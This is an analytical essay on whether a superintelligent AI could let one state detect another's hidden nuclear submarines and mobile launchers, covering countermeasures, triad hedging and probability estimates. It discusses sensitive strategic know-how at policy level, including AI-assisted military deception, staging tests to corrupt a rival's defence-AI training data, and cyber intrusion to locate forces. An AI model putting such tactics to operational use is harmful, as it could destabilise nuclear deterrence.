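Soviet engineers knew that American microphones could hear their submarines. A hider facing a detection method discovered by a superintelligence might know only that its submarines were no longer safe, or not even that. Buff listed general responses to his imaginary detector, MAGIC, and many of them assume that the hider knows how the detector works. The table shows whether each main type of response depends on that knowledge.

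| Response | What the hider has to know | Value against an effect it does not understand |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the signature | What causes the trace | Low, apart from sailing slower and deeper |
| Add noise | What the sensor measures | Very low |
| Deploy decoys | Every feature the finder checks | High if the decoys are real submarines or launchers, otherwise low |
| Attack the sensors | Which equipment does the detecting | Moderate |
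| Change patrol areas and habits | Where the method works badly | Moderate |
| Use the same sensor for defence | How to build it | None |

#### Reducing the signature

Buff's example is a detector that senses heavy rotating machinery. Engineers could redesign or shield the machinery, but only if they knew the detector was sensing it. Sailing slower and deeper would weaken many traces that reach the surface, but would not change the hull's magnetism. A wrong guess could even make a submarine easier to detect. For example, quieter submarines tend to be larger, and a larger hull pushes more water aside.

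Removing one source of noise can also leave another in place. Soviet engineers quietened much of the Victor III submarine's machinery, but the Americans could still hear the low-frequency beat of its propeller. Admiral James Watkins, who then headed the US Navy, told Congress in 1984 that long towed lines of microphones covering those frequencies had worked "every time".

A crew on land can eliminate its radio signature by switching off its radio. Long and Green cite a Russian officer's claim, based on Western press reports, that American satellites located Soviet rail-mobile missiles in the 1980s from their coded radio traffic. Iraq avoided this kind of detection in 1991 by using landlines and couriers. A nuclear crew that did the same would be slower to receive an order to fire, and sensors that don't depend on radio could still detect it.

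#### Adding noise

Noise hides a signature only if the sensor picks up both. A loudspeaker can hide a submarine's sound but has no effect on a magnetometer. Noise can be very effective against a known sensor. In the earlier example of 100,000 ocean cells, doubling the noise would cut the finder's detection rate from 40% of looks to about 1%, at the same rate of false contacts.

A hider that does not know what the sensor measures can only guess how to evade it. It could send its submarines into stormy or busy waters, where several kinds of background noise are high at once, but none of them might be the kind that interferes with the sensor.

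#### Decoys

A decoy that copies only a submarine's sound would not fool a sensor that detects something else. It might help the searching side, because a contact that sounds like a submarine but lacks the signature the new sensor detects is probably a decoy. If the hiding side doesn't know what that signature is, only another real submarine is certain to reproduce it.

Buff suggests a version of this. The US Navy converted four of its Ohio-class SSBNs to carry conventional cruise missiles, and from a distance they look almost the same as the others. If crews of each type sometimes imitated the other's patrols, an enemy might not know which boats carried nuclear missiles. Suppose ten SSBNs and the four converted boats were at sea. An attacker who could strike only ten of the 14 and chose at random would have a one-in-1,001 chance of picking all ten SSBNs. But an attacker with enough weapons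 would strike all 14, so using real submarines as decoys would be very expensive.

Launchers without missiles would be cheaper, but a sensor that responded to the missile or warhead would expose them as empty.

#### Attacking the sensors

A hider can destroy a sensor without understanding how the sensor works, as long as it knows which equipment to attack. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that a state in a crisis could destroy or impair satellites, leaving gaps in coverage for its launchers to move through. She thought this less likely in peacetime because it would be provocative.

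The hider can detect some sensors when they are used. Stefanick notes that a submarine can generally hear active sonar from much farther away than the sonar can detect the submarine. A passive sensor emits nothing, though the hider might still spot the ship or aircraft that carries it. If the new method were only software for satellites already in orbit, the hider might have to attack all of those satellites to stop it. The finder could treat that attack as the start of a war and strike at once.

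#### Moving, and changing habits

Bastions protect submarines by keeping hunters at a distance, so they would help against any new sensor that worked only at short range. They would help much less against satellites. Arctic ice offers some protection from satellites because they cannot watch the water surface beneath it, but China's submarines patrol waters without ice.

A hider can also change its habits. If the finder trained its detector on years of peacetime patrols, switching to new depths, speeds and waters might make the detector less reliable. This takes little effort and doesn't require knowledge of the effect the detector relies on, but a hider that doesn't know where the method works could move into waters where it works better.

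#### Using the discovery for defence

Buff asks whether a hunted submarine could use MAGIC as well as the hunter. If it could, its crew might see an attack submarine coming and avoid it. But the hiding side could not build the sensor without understanding the effect. If the hunter's sensor is on a satellite, a submarine would gain little from carrying one too.

### Finding one's own signature

The hider can investigate the effect on its own submarines without waiting for a spy to explain it. It knows exactly where they have been and can change a propeller or hull coating between patrols to see what difference that makes. The finder cannot experiment on an enemy's submarines this way, so a hider with a good enough AI would be better placed to discover what its own submarines give off.

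The US Navy did something similar after SOSUS detected American submarines. Designers tried to build submarines that SOSUS could not detect, while SOSUS scientists tried to detect them. This contest revealed unexpected tones from the propeller of the submarine Thresher during her early trials. Morse told Congress that the Navy would not have made such progress in quieting its submarines without good measurements of them.

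A hider with a much weaker AI might miss the trace, or find it only after the finder had built a working system. The hider also has to measure the right quantity. A navy that measured only sound would learn nothing about an unknown change in the water.

Each time the finder uses a new detection method, the hider gets another chance to learn about it. For years the US intelligence community was reluctant to share SOSUS information with the forces that hunted submarines. When those forces followed up a SOSUS contact on a Soviet submarine, they used only passive methods so the crew would not realise they had been found. They often trained against friendly vessels or fishing trawlers. A finder that protects a discovery this carefully gets less practice against the enemy submarines it would have to destroy.

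### Deception with AI

Lalwani raised RAND researcher Edward Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception enough to offset the gains AI brings to surveillance. She used it to question whether the searching side could ever be certain it had located every weapon, since it would also have to be certain it had seen through every deception.

A hider could use AI to plan decoy movements, generate false radio traffic and test its disguises against copies of the finder's likely software. It could also mislead the finder in peacetime. Winter-Levy argued that rivals could stage missile tests to corrupt the data used to train an AI for missile defence. A navy could do the same with its patrols.

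Deception gives the hider an advantage that a better detector cannot fully remove. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that the hider is holding back a trick that will conceal at least one submarine in wartime. The attacker then cannot be more than 90% confident of destroying every submarine, even if its detector has never failed in peacetime.

Geist's argument is stronger against the accumulation argument than against the discovery argument. An AI can design convincing fakes of known signatures such as sound, radar echoes and radio traffic, but it cannot deliberately fake a trace that neither it nor its owner knows about. If the finder relied on such a trace, the hider's most sophisticated decoys might fail, while a real submarine or a change of habits would still work. The hider's AI could close this gap by finding the trace itself, but that takes time.

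### A sudden or secret lead

The reply to Geist is that the finder may be able to strike before the hider works out what to imitate. Winter-Levy accepted that very fast AI progress could create dangerous periods when this is possible, but pointed out that many defences are simple and don't require the most advanced AI. Lalwani cited work by Thomas MacDonald, a nuclear policy researcher, on measures such as netting over roads and decoy launchers. Winter-Levy added that launchers could drive faster, which would greatly enlarge the area an attacker had to cover.

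A window also has to stay open long enough for the finder to test the system and for its leaders to trust it. The Soviet case shows that a window can last for many years, but the Soviets were slow to respond for reasons that AI might change. The finder's superintelligence would shorten B, while a capable AI on the hider's side could shorten A by redesigning noisy parts or checking their quality, though neither would remove the time it takes to refit a fleet.

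A cautious hider can begin to adapt before it learns of any discovery. In the 1960s the US Navy planned for Soviet submarines as good as its own, although quiet ones did not appear until the late 1970s. In 1970 it first identified the Alfa, a Soviet attack submarine that it believed could reach 45 knots and dive to between 600 and 760 metres. It reacted strongly, beginning major torpedo programmes in 1972. The Alfa's real limits were about 41 knots and 340 metres, and only six entered regular service. A navy that reacts this readily will waste money on false alarms, but it is less likely to be unprepared when a threat is real.

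Reacting in a hurry can be dangerous. Winter-Levy warned that faster launchers are more likely to have accidents, and that governments worried about interception might cut communications or let lower-ranking commanders decide when to fire. Long and Green expect states that feel exposed to disperse their weapons and delegate launch authority in a crisis. Dispersing the weapons could trigger the early strike that Fetter and Sankaran warn about.

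## Mixed nuclear forces as a hedge against an unknown breakthrough

A state can prepare for a detection method it has never heard of by keeping forces that survive in different ways. Quieter machinery, camouflage and most decoys work only against sensors the hider already knows about. A state with warheads under the sea, on vehicles and in silos does not have to predict which of them a discovery will expose, as long as no single discovery exposes them all. Strategists call the combination of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers a triad, and each part a leg.

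### What a single effect could expose

Submarines, launchers and bombers leave very different traces, in different surroundings.

| Trace | SSBN on patrol | Mobile launcher | Bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trail in the water | Possibly detectable | None | None |
| Neutrinos from a reactor | Detectable only with enormous detectors | None | None |
| Radar echo | Blocked by seawater | Strong, but like a lorry's | Strong, unless the aircraft is stealthy |
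| Engine exhaust | None | Possibly detectable | Detectable in flight |
| Neutrons from the warhead | Blocked by a few metres of water | Detectable within about 100 metres | Detectable at similar range |

Bombers on the ground rely on warning of an attack rather than on hiding. Better radar might expose stealth bombers in the air, but it would not detect a submarine at patrol depth.

Silos do not depend on hiding either, so a new sensor would not make the 400 American ones any easier to destroy.

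All these forces have only warheads in common, so a way to detect warheads from far away would come closest to exposing everything. Known physics makes that unlikely, because four kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium gives off about ten watts of heat, compared with the 30 million watts that a slow submarine's reactor might release. An undiscovered emission from plutonium is as unlikely as one from reactors, because people have worked beside plutonium with sensitive detectors for about 80 years.

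### How much a shared cause matters

Suppose that a state has three kinds of force, and that over some period an enemy has an independent 10% chance of exposing each. The chance that it exposes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now add a 5% chance of some shared cause that exposes all three together. If c is the chance of the shared cause, p the separate chance for each kind of force and n the number of kinds, the chance of total exposure is

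c + (1 − c)pⁿ

This comes to 5.1%, about 50 times higher than before.

| Kinds of force | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 5% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Two | 1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |

If there is a 5% chance that a single cause would expose every kind of nuclear force at once, adding a second kind removes most of the danger that variety can remove, and adding a third reduces the danger by less than one more percentage point. Nobody has estimated the real figures, but a state that uses this reasoning to justify a third or fourth kind of force has to believe that such a shared cause is very unlikely.

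A mixed force is also more likely to suffer a partial failure. If each of three kinds of force has an independent 10% risk of being exposed, the chance that the enemy exposes at least one is 27%. That could be dangerous even if the other two still work. Thomas Mahnken and Bryan Clark warn in a chapter of *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent* (Medcalf, Mansted and colleagues, 2020) that American leaders who thought their submarines vulnerable might be more likely to strike first with land-based missiles and bombers, before an enemy could destroy those too.

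When the discoveries are unrelated, their timing helps the side hiding its forces. Suppose an enemy exposes all three kinds of force, each at a random time over 20 years, and each stays exposed for four years before its owner adapts. The chance that all three are ever exposed at once is about 10%. Overlap would be much more likely if the discoveries came from one burst of research.

### When the finder is a researcher

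A sonar array that finds submarines does not help find launchers. But a superintelligence could work on detecting submarine trails, tracking launchers and intercepting missiles at the same time, so its owner's research lead might produce several otherwise unrelated discoveries within a few years.

The lead would improve its owner's chances against every kind of force, but it would not make the discoveries certain, because they depend on the forces leaving usable traces. A submarine might leave one when a disguised launcher does not.

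A second calculation allows for this. Suppose that a rival has a 10% chance of gaining a decisive research lead, and that its chance of exposing each of three kinds of force is 50% with the lead and 5% without it. Each kind then faces an overall risk of 9.5%. If the three risks were independent, the chance of total exposure would be about 0.09%. Because they all depend on the lead, it is about 1.3%, roughly 15 times as high. Variety still greatly reduces the risk of total exposure, which would be 9.5% for a state with only one kind of force.

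A lead in research could also produce tools that work against several types of nuclear forces. A large group of cheap radar satellites could follow launchers on roads and search the sea surface for trails, if submarines leave any that radar can detect.

An AI might also find hidden forces without any new signature by breaking into the networks of their headquarters, which knows roughly where its launchers are and where its submarines patrol. James Wirtz, in another chapter of Medcalf and colleagues, lists cyber-attacks among the unforeseen threats that could undermine SSBNs, along with AI that finds unknown signatures in existing ocean data. A navy can limit the damage by letting captains choose their own routes and report nothing while on patrol. That would be harder for an army whose launchers need fuel, guards and new orders.

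### What American reviews have planned for

The US government's 2010 review of its nuclear policy called for enough forces in each leg of the triad to allow "shifting weight" to another leg if one developed unexpected technical or operational problems, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). Miles (2019) explains in *Implementing the Hedge Strategy in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review* that, in practice, the plans that followed covered only faults in America's own weapons. The 2018 review added enemy breakthroughs to the risks planners must cover.

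Miles, a fellow at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory who was giving his personal views, turned that policy into a test. He held that an enemy should have to solve more than one "hard problem" before it could threaten America's ability to retaliate. He divided possible setbacks into more and less likely ones, and counted an enemy learning to detect American SSBNs as less likely. A force passes if it can still retaliate after any single setback or any two of the more likely ones.

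The test doesn't cover two of the less likely setbacks happening together. For example, large-scale missile defence would threaten both land-based and submarine-launched missiles, because both follow ballistic paths through space. That would leave bombers and cruise missiles, and a way to detect stealthy cruise missiles would threaten those too. Two breakthroughs could therefore be enough to defeat all three legs of the triad. It is reasonable to treat this as too remote to plan for if hard problems are solved one at a time, but a superintelligence working across many fields might solve several together.

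Miles also shows that variety alone is not enough, because each part of a force has to be able to retaliate by itself. If half the force could survive a first strike but not get past enemy defences, and the other half could get past them but not survive, an enemy could defeat one half on the ground and the other in the air.

In 2023 a commission appointed by Congress to examine the country's strategic posture proposed a broader mix of nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commission on the U.S. Strategic Posture*, the commission recommended that the United States prepare to put warheads in reserve onto its missiles, buy more bombers and SSBNs than planned, and study whether some of its new Sentinel land-based missiles could be road-mobile. The Congressional Research Service also lists a proposal to plan for continuous patrols by the new B-21 bomber.

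Road-mobile missiles would do the most to hedge against a breakthrough in detecting submarines, because they would give the United States a second force that survives by hiding. Adding warheads to missiles in silos would help less, because it would make each silo a more valuable target without making it harder to destroy.

Additional submarines or bombers would not arrive quickly. A speaker at a November 2023 briefing, transcribed in the Defence Writers Group's *Congressional Commission* (2023), said they were "years down the road".

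The treaty that limited American and Russian long-range warheads expired in February 2026, so the United States could now load its reserve warheads without breaking a legal limit. In 2025 Congress set aside money to reopen submarine missile tubes that the Navy had closed to comply with the treaty. Reopening them would let each submarine carry more missiles, which would help against a larger enemy arsenal but increase what the United States would lose if someone learned to find its submarines.

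### Five national mixes

The table sets out how five states' forces survive, using the January 2026 estimates given earlier.

| State | Forces that hide | Forces that do not | What a discovery about submarines would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SSBNs | Silo missiles, bombers | Silo missiles and bombers, both dependent on warning |
| Russia | SSBNs, mobile launchers | Silo missiles, bombers | Mobile launchers, silo missiles and bombers |
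| China | SSBNs, mobile launchers | Silo missiles, bombers | Mobile launchers, silo missiles and bombers |
| France | SSBNs | Fighters with nuclear missiles | Fighters |
| United Kingdom | SSBNs | None | Nothing |

The United States has a nuclear triad, but only its submarines are hidden. Russia and China can hide both submarines at sea and mobile missile launchers on land. Relying on two different surroundings gives them better protection against an unforeseen sensor, at least in a crisis, when the launchers leave garrison.

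China relies mainly on its land-based missiles, though in September 2025 it paraded nuclear missiles for launch from land, sea and air together for the first time. Fiona Cunningham, also in Medcalf and colleagues, says that Chinese strategists value their submarines as a hedge against American missile defence. She expects China to keep relying mainly on land-based missiles unless major technological changes make them less effective, because geography, a lack of allies and strong American anti-submarine forces hamper its submarines. A discovery that exposed submarines would therefore weaken China's nuclear forces less than one that exposed land-based launchers.

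France gave up its land-based missiles in the 1990s. Its nuclear-armed fighters would give it some protection against a new way to find submarines, but they fly from a few known bases. In March 2025 President Macron announced that another air base, at Luxeuil, would receive fighters armed with a new hypersonic nuclear missile by 2035, which would give an attacker one more base to destroy.

### Britain's single system

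Britain is the clearest case of a state without a hedge. In the Cabinet Office's *Trident Alternatives Review* (2013), officials compared Britain's SSBNs with aircraft, ships, silos and attack submarines carrying cruise missiles. They concluded that SSBNs on continuous patrol gave the "highest level of assurance" available from a single system. They accepted that tracking submarines "may improve over time" but expected it to remain much harder than finding ships or fixed sites.

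The officials dropped silos because an enemy would know where they were, and Britain might have to launch as soon as it detected an attack. They rejected mobile launchers because Britain had never built one and would have trouble protecting and moving them at home. They compared these systems under known threats. None of the options they costed added a second nuclear system to a full fleet of four SSBNs, so the review has no estimate of what insurance against an unknown threat would cost.

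British officials expected a warhead for a cruise missile to take about 24 years, from 2016 to 2040. Experiments that replace live nuclear tests would set the pace for roughly the first decade. AI might shorten the design work and some of the testing, but if Britain began only after losing confidence in its submarines, it would probably spend many years with nothing to replace them.

In its *Written statement to Parliament* (2013), the UK government kept its submarines and continuous patrols. In June 2025 Britain announced that it would buy 12 F-35A fighters, which can carry American nuclear bombs, and join NATO's nuclear mission. The bombs would remain under American control, so the aircraft would help Britain only if the American president approved the bombs' use.

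### Cost, accidents and concentration

Maintaining several kinds of nuclear forces is expensive. Mahnken and Clark put each of America's new Columbia-class SSBNs at $6–7 billion, more than twice the cost of its predecessor after inflation. In 2024 the Pentagon raised its estimate for the Sentinel programme to about $141 billion, 81% above the previous figure. The Atlantic Council's *In defense of the US maintaining a balanced nuclear triad* calls the triad the best way to keep deterrence effective at a reasonable cost, but a smaller state has less money to pay for one.

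Paying for a mixed force could weaken Britain's existing submarine fleet. Cabinet Office officials found that it would take four ballistic missile submarines to keep one continuously at sea. If Britain gave up one submarine to pay for aircraft, its patrols would have gaps that an enemy could exploit with existing sensors, and the breakthrough that the aircraft are meant to guard against may never happen.

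Each additional kind of nuclear force also adds a risk of accidents. If three forces each had a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident every year, the chance of at least one such accident would be nearly three in 1,000 a year. The commission's idea of continuous bomber patrols would be worrying if the aircraft carried nuclear weapons. American B-52s on airborne alert crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, scattering plutonium both times, and the United States then ended the flights. A country with missiles in silos would depend more on launching them after a warning if it lost confidence in its submarines, and the warning might be false.

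Warheads are also becoming concentrated in fewer submarines. Wirtz notes that the United States had 31 SSBNs in one generation and 18 in the next, and plans only 12 in the Columbia class. If the trend continued, the generation after that would have seven. He thinks only the submarines' ability to survive justifies their cost, so any doubt about that ability would undermine support for the whole fleet.

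Mahnken and Clark call submarines the most survivable leg of the triad but also the "most brittle", because losing one boat removes all its missiles. They expect that only one Columbia-class boat would be on alert in each of the Atlantic and Pacific, with one or two others at sea as a backup. An enemy might be able to stop a submarine from firing without sinking it. A submarine usually has to slow down and come up to shallow depth to launch, and repeated attacks with cheap torpedoes or depth charges could force it to keep evading instead.

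An opinion piece in Armed Forces Press argues that better detection would rule out relying on submarines alone, and suggests mobile land-based missiles to make up for a weaker submarine force. The United States is instead developing a nuclear cruise missile for its attack submarines. This would spread warheads over more boats, but attack submarines also disturb the water and carry reactors, so a discovery that exposed ballistic missile submarines might well expose them too.

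## How much weight "a superintelligence would find a way" deserves

How much a state should spend to hedge against an unknown breakthrough depends on how likely the breakthrough is. People who expect one often can't say what it will be. They reason that hidden forces look safe only because people haven't worked out how to find them, and that a superintelligence would find a way because it would be far better at working things out.

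The claim that "a superintelligence would find a way" applies equally well to any goal that people have failed to reach, so its strength here has to come from facts about nuclear forces and where they hide. It also conflates the first two premises of the discovery argument, that a usable effect exists and that a superintelligence would find it. The second premise is much easier to believe than the first.

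### Why the argument is hard to dismiss

Experts have often been wrong about what nature allows, even after careful calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Nobody had yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. In 1954 the designers of the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

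Errors of that size would matter only for some signatures. If an estimate of a submarine's internal waves were 100 times too low, navies might be able to detect them. But depth weakens a slow submarine's surface waves by a factor of about 10⁶⁴, so an error like Kelvin's would not make those waves detectable.

People also miss things that are in plain view. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei gives the example of CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A small number of researchers make such discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests to Amodei that skill matters more than luck. He thinks they could come ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. The comparison with submarines is imperfect because bacteria had already evolved a working mechanism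 for biologists to notice, and nobody knows whether the sea contains an equivalent for detecting them.

Supporters' argument that many effects each get a chance is weaker because those chances are linked. The earlier figure of 64%, for 50 effects with a 2% chance each, assumed that the effects succeed or fail independently. But they all depend on how much a quiet, deep submarine disturbs its surroundings, which is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it disturbs them a lot, so that each effect has a 20% chance of working, and a 90% chance that none can work. Each effect still has a 2% chance on average, but the chance that at least one works is now only about 10%.

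### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Ord and colleagues turned the possibility of expert error into a formula. Let X be an event that an expert considers very unlikely, and A the possibility that the expert's argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The expert's figure is only P(X | A), the probability of the event X if the argument A is sound. In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

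Flawed arguments are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them got the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do. They also describe a safety study for an American particle collider with a flaw that nobody corrected until the machine had run for five years. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster at Europe's Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the reasoning must be far greater than that.

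The same applies to the argument that no new law of physics would expose submarines. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-100 chance that a usable signal exists. The probability of a usable signal is then about one in 100,000, even if the physics alone seems to rule it out.

The formula changes almost nothing for the trail a submarine leaves in the water. Ord and colleagues point out that the possibility of error matters mainly when the calculated probability is tiny, and that it might move a 10% estimate only to 10.001%. Nobody has calculated a tiny probability for the trail, because nobody has published the measurements needed to do so.

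A conclusion is less likely to be wrong if a second, independent argument supports it. Physicists who assessed the black-hole risk gave three arguments, each of which would still hold if the previous one failed. Neutrino detection has similar support, because the calculated rate agrees with measurements from detectors beside power reactors.

The formula also applies to an attacker's estimate of success. Ord and colleagues note that doubts about an argument lower a very high probability, just as they raise a very low one. Suppose an AI's analysis gives a 99.9% chance of destroying every hidden weapon, but there is a 2% chance that the analysis is flawed, in which case the attack has only a 50% chance of success. The real risk of failure is about 1.1%, 11 times the AI's estimate. Unknown errors therefore increase the risk to both the hider and the attacker beyond what each expects.

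*Big Bang, Low Bar (2023)*, which is about catastrophic risks from AI, considers the objection that if tiny probabilities mattered whenever the stakes were high enough, they would rule out almost any action. It argues in reply that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The size of the probability matters for hidden nuclear forces too. A government could reasonably ignore a one-in-100,000 chance of a new physical law and spend the money on preventing accidents, but it should not ignore a chance of several per cent that someone will exploit an overlooked effect.

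### What intelligence can get out of data

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superintelligence, argued in the short story *That Alien Message* (2008) that clever reasoners need far less data than people suppose. In the story, a civilisation much cleverer than ours receives a few coarse pictures from another universe, coded in the flickering of stars, and works out much of that universe's physics. He adds that a superintelligence watching a webcam video of a falling apple would be considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame. He accepts that the amount of data limits what anyone can learn from it, but thinks people wrongly assume that humans come close to that limit.

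A computational physicist replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* by estimating the gravity between two apples. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. The physicist also made the apples' acceleration about ten times too small, apparently by forgetting to divide by their mass, but the difference between the forces is so large that this error does not affect the conclusion.

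More videos might not help either. Two apples side by side alter the flow of air around them, and the air might push them together in a way that looks like gravity. Henry Cavendish measured the real force in the 1790s with an apparatus shielded from air currents.

Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be one of the hypotheses considered. Similarly, a superintelligence could list the right detection effect on the first day, among thousands of wrong ones, and still need measurements at sea to learn which was real.

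Information theory sets a limit that applies to any reasoner. Suppose a submarine is in one of N patches of sea, and a sensor measures every patch on each look, with random noise that follows a bell curve. If the signature is d times as strong as the noise's typical swing, nobody can reliably pick out the right patch in fewer than about

2 ln(N) / d²

looks. With 100,000 patches and a trail a tenth as strong as the noise, that is about 2,300 looks, or more than six years at one look a day. A moving submarine takes even longer to find, because there are many more possible paths than patches. If the trail were as strong as the noise, the minimum would fall to 23 looks.

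To beat this limit, a superintelligence would have to find something better to measure or predict the noise well enough to subtract it, because thinking harder about the same readings wouldn't be enough. Small errors in a forecast of a chaotic system grow exponentially, so, as Amodei points out, even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. Suppose the errors in a forecast of the sea's small internal motions double every ten minutes. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about 100 minutes.

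### A claim that no result could refute

If researchers keep failing to find a way to expose submarines, a supporter of the argument can say they were not clever enough. If a superintelligence fails, the supporter can say a greater one would succeed. Because the claim fits every outcome, it gives no reason to expect one over another.

A failed search can count as evidence against the claim if supporters say how likely the search was to succeed if there were something to find. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a usable effect exists, and a 60% chance that a superintelligence would find it if it did. If the superintelligence searches and finds nothing, the chance that the effect exists falls to about 9%. If it had a 90% chance of finding the effect, that figure would be about 2%. The government that ran the search could draw this conclusion even if outsiders never heard about it.

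The same argument would also imply that a superintelligence could build a perpetual motion machine, since people have failed to build one and a superintelligence is far cleverer than people. The laws of physics forbid perpetual motion but do not forbid detecting a submarine, so we have to examine the physics of each goal before deciding how much a superintelligence could help.

Writing about science in general, Amodei says that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust" and lists what else limits progress, including slow experiments, missing data and physical laws. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and he is not sure that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by building a bigger accelerator sooner. He also rejects the opposite view, that greater intelligence would add very little, and expects AI to find ways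 around many of these limits over time. The owner of an AI searching for hidden nuclear forces could get around a lack of data by sending out ships to collect it.

### The hider's superintelligence

The argument that a superintelligence would find a way to detect submarines applies equally to hiding them. If the two sides have equally good AI, the argument favours neither, and the outcome depends on which task is easier. The hider needs only a few of its weapons to survive, but it may not know what it has to hide.

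*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. By 2040, before the last of the 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment, the field would be where people would otherwise expect it to be about a century later. The scenario is meant as an illustration rather than a prediction.

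But engineers who design quieter submarines and better decoys could also work ten times faster. If both sides sped up equally, the contest would reach the same point as after a century of ordinary research. The main difference is that submarines are harder to replace than software and sensors. A navy keeps a submarine for decades, so even a hider with excellent AI might have to rely on hulls designed before the speed-up.

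The usual reply to the symmetry objection is that one side may have better AI. Pimpale expects the Russian armed forces to rely on openly available models several years behind the best, because depending on American or Chinese systems would be a security risk. He also thinks a state with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could produce the next one. Nikita Lalwani, who doubts that AI will soon undermine deterrence, told 80,000 Hours that a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it in weeks or months, "could really change the calculus".

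This reply is convincing for Russia or North Korea, but much less so for China, which has a strong AI industry. Pimpale is very unsure who will lead, and thinks slower AI progress would favour China because of its industrial capacity. He suspects that leading AI companies have similar abilities partly because researchers take secrets with them when they change jobs. If governments treated those secrets as a matter of national security, the leaks might stop and a gap could open.

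An attacker would also have to know that it was ahead. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* cites Sputnik in 1957 and the recent shock over the Chinese company DeepSeek as signs that states misjudge their rivals' technology. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but an AI model releases no such particles. A state that believed it had a five-year lead might face a rival that had already found the same trace and changed its patrols.

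### Multiplying the chances

Suppose one state builds a superintelligence and then has ten years to expose another state's submarines and mobile launchers through a discovery. Five steps must succeed. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it succeeded.

| Step | Optimistic | Middle | Sceptical | What the chance mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A usable effect exists | 80% | 20% | 2% | Whether a slow, deep submarine's trace reaches a sensor |
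| The AI finds and confirms it | 90% | 60% | 30% | Whether existing records already contain the trace |
| Its owner builds the system at scale | 80% | 50% | 20% | Whether satellites can do the sensing |
| The system and known methods together cover every hidden force | 60% | 30% | 10% | Whether the launchers are in garrison or dispersed |
| It works before the other side responds | 60% | 30% | 10% | How large the lead in AI is |
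| **All five** | **21%** | **0.5%** | **0.001%** | |

Nobody has measured these chances, and the figures only illustrate positions people hold. Someone convinced by Sanchez's sceptical survey might choose 2% for the first step. In the middle column, the first two steps together come to 12%, between the 4% and 36% that the historical record suggested for 50 years of research.

The symmetry objection has a large effect on the last step. Suppose the finder has a 60% chance of beating the response if it has a lead that no rival can close, and a 10% chance otherwise. A 40% chance of such a lead then gives the middle figure of 30%. In this model, the final answer is six times higher if AI capabilities are very unequal than if they are equal.

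The first step, whether a usable effect exists, matters most. Because the chances are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the result, so the most uncertain one has the largest influence. The first step varies 40-fold between the optimistic and sceptical columns, while the others vary three- to six-fold. Changing only the first step in the middle column moves the result between 0.05% and 2.2%, while changing any other single step keeps it between 0.2% and 1.1%.

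A very large lead in AI might make it nearly certain that whoever had it could find the effect if it exists, build the system and beat the response. The middle estimate would then rise to 6%. Against Britain, which has no launchers to find, it would rise to 20%, the same as the chance that the effect exists. With the original figures for the other steps, the high, middle and low estimates for Britain are 35%, 1.8% and 0.01%.

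Multiplying a long series of probabilities, as here, can make an outcome look less likely than it is. The steps are related, since a strong trace would be easier both to find and to build a system around. The choice of column matters even more. If the optimistic column has a 25% chance of being right, the middle one 50% and the sceptical one 25%, the average is about 5.5%, and nearly all of that comes from the optimistic column.

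Ord's formula leads to the same conclusion. A sceptic who thinks there is a 10% chance that the optimists are right has to accept a total probability of at least 2%, not one in 80,000. But even someone who is certain of the optimistic column gets only about one in five, which is far too low to justify saying that a superintelligence would find a way.

### Grades of credibility

A claim about a future discovery deserves more or less weight depending on what kind of discovery it is.

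| Kind of claim | Example | What people can check now | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better processing of a known signature | AI for passive sonar | How much fainter a sound it can detect | High for gradual gains, low for exposing a whole fleet |
| New instrument for a known signature | A more sensitive magnetometer | How the signal fades, and the natural noise | High for a better sensor, low for one that can search an ocean |
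| Unexploited effect that someone has named | A trail of internal waves | How long the trail lasts, and how often nature imitates it | Uncertain until someone measures it |
| Unexploited effect that nobody has named | "Unknown unknowns" | Only the historical rate of such discoveries | Perhaps a few per cent |
| New law of physics | An undiscovered particle from reactors | Whether laboratories should already have seen it | About one in 100,000 on the figures above |
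| Signal that known physics rules out | Radar that finds a hull at patrol depth | The calculation itself | Only the chance that the calculation is wrong |

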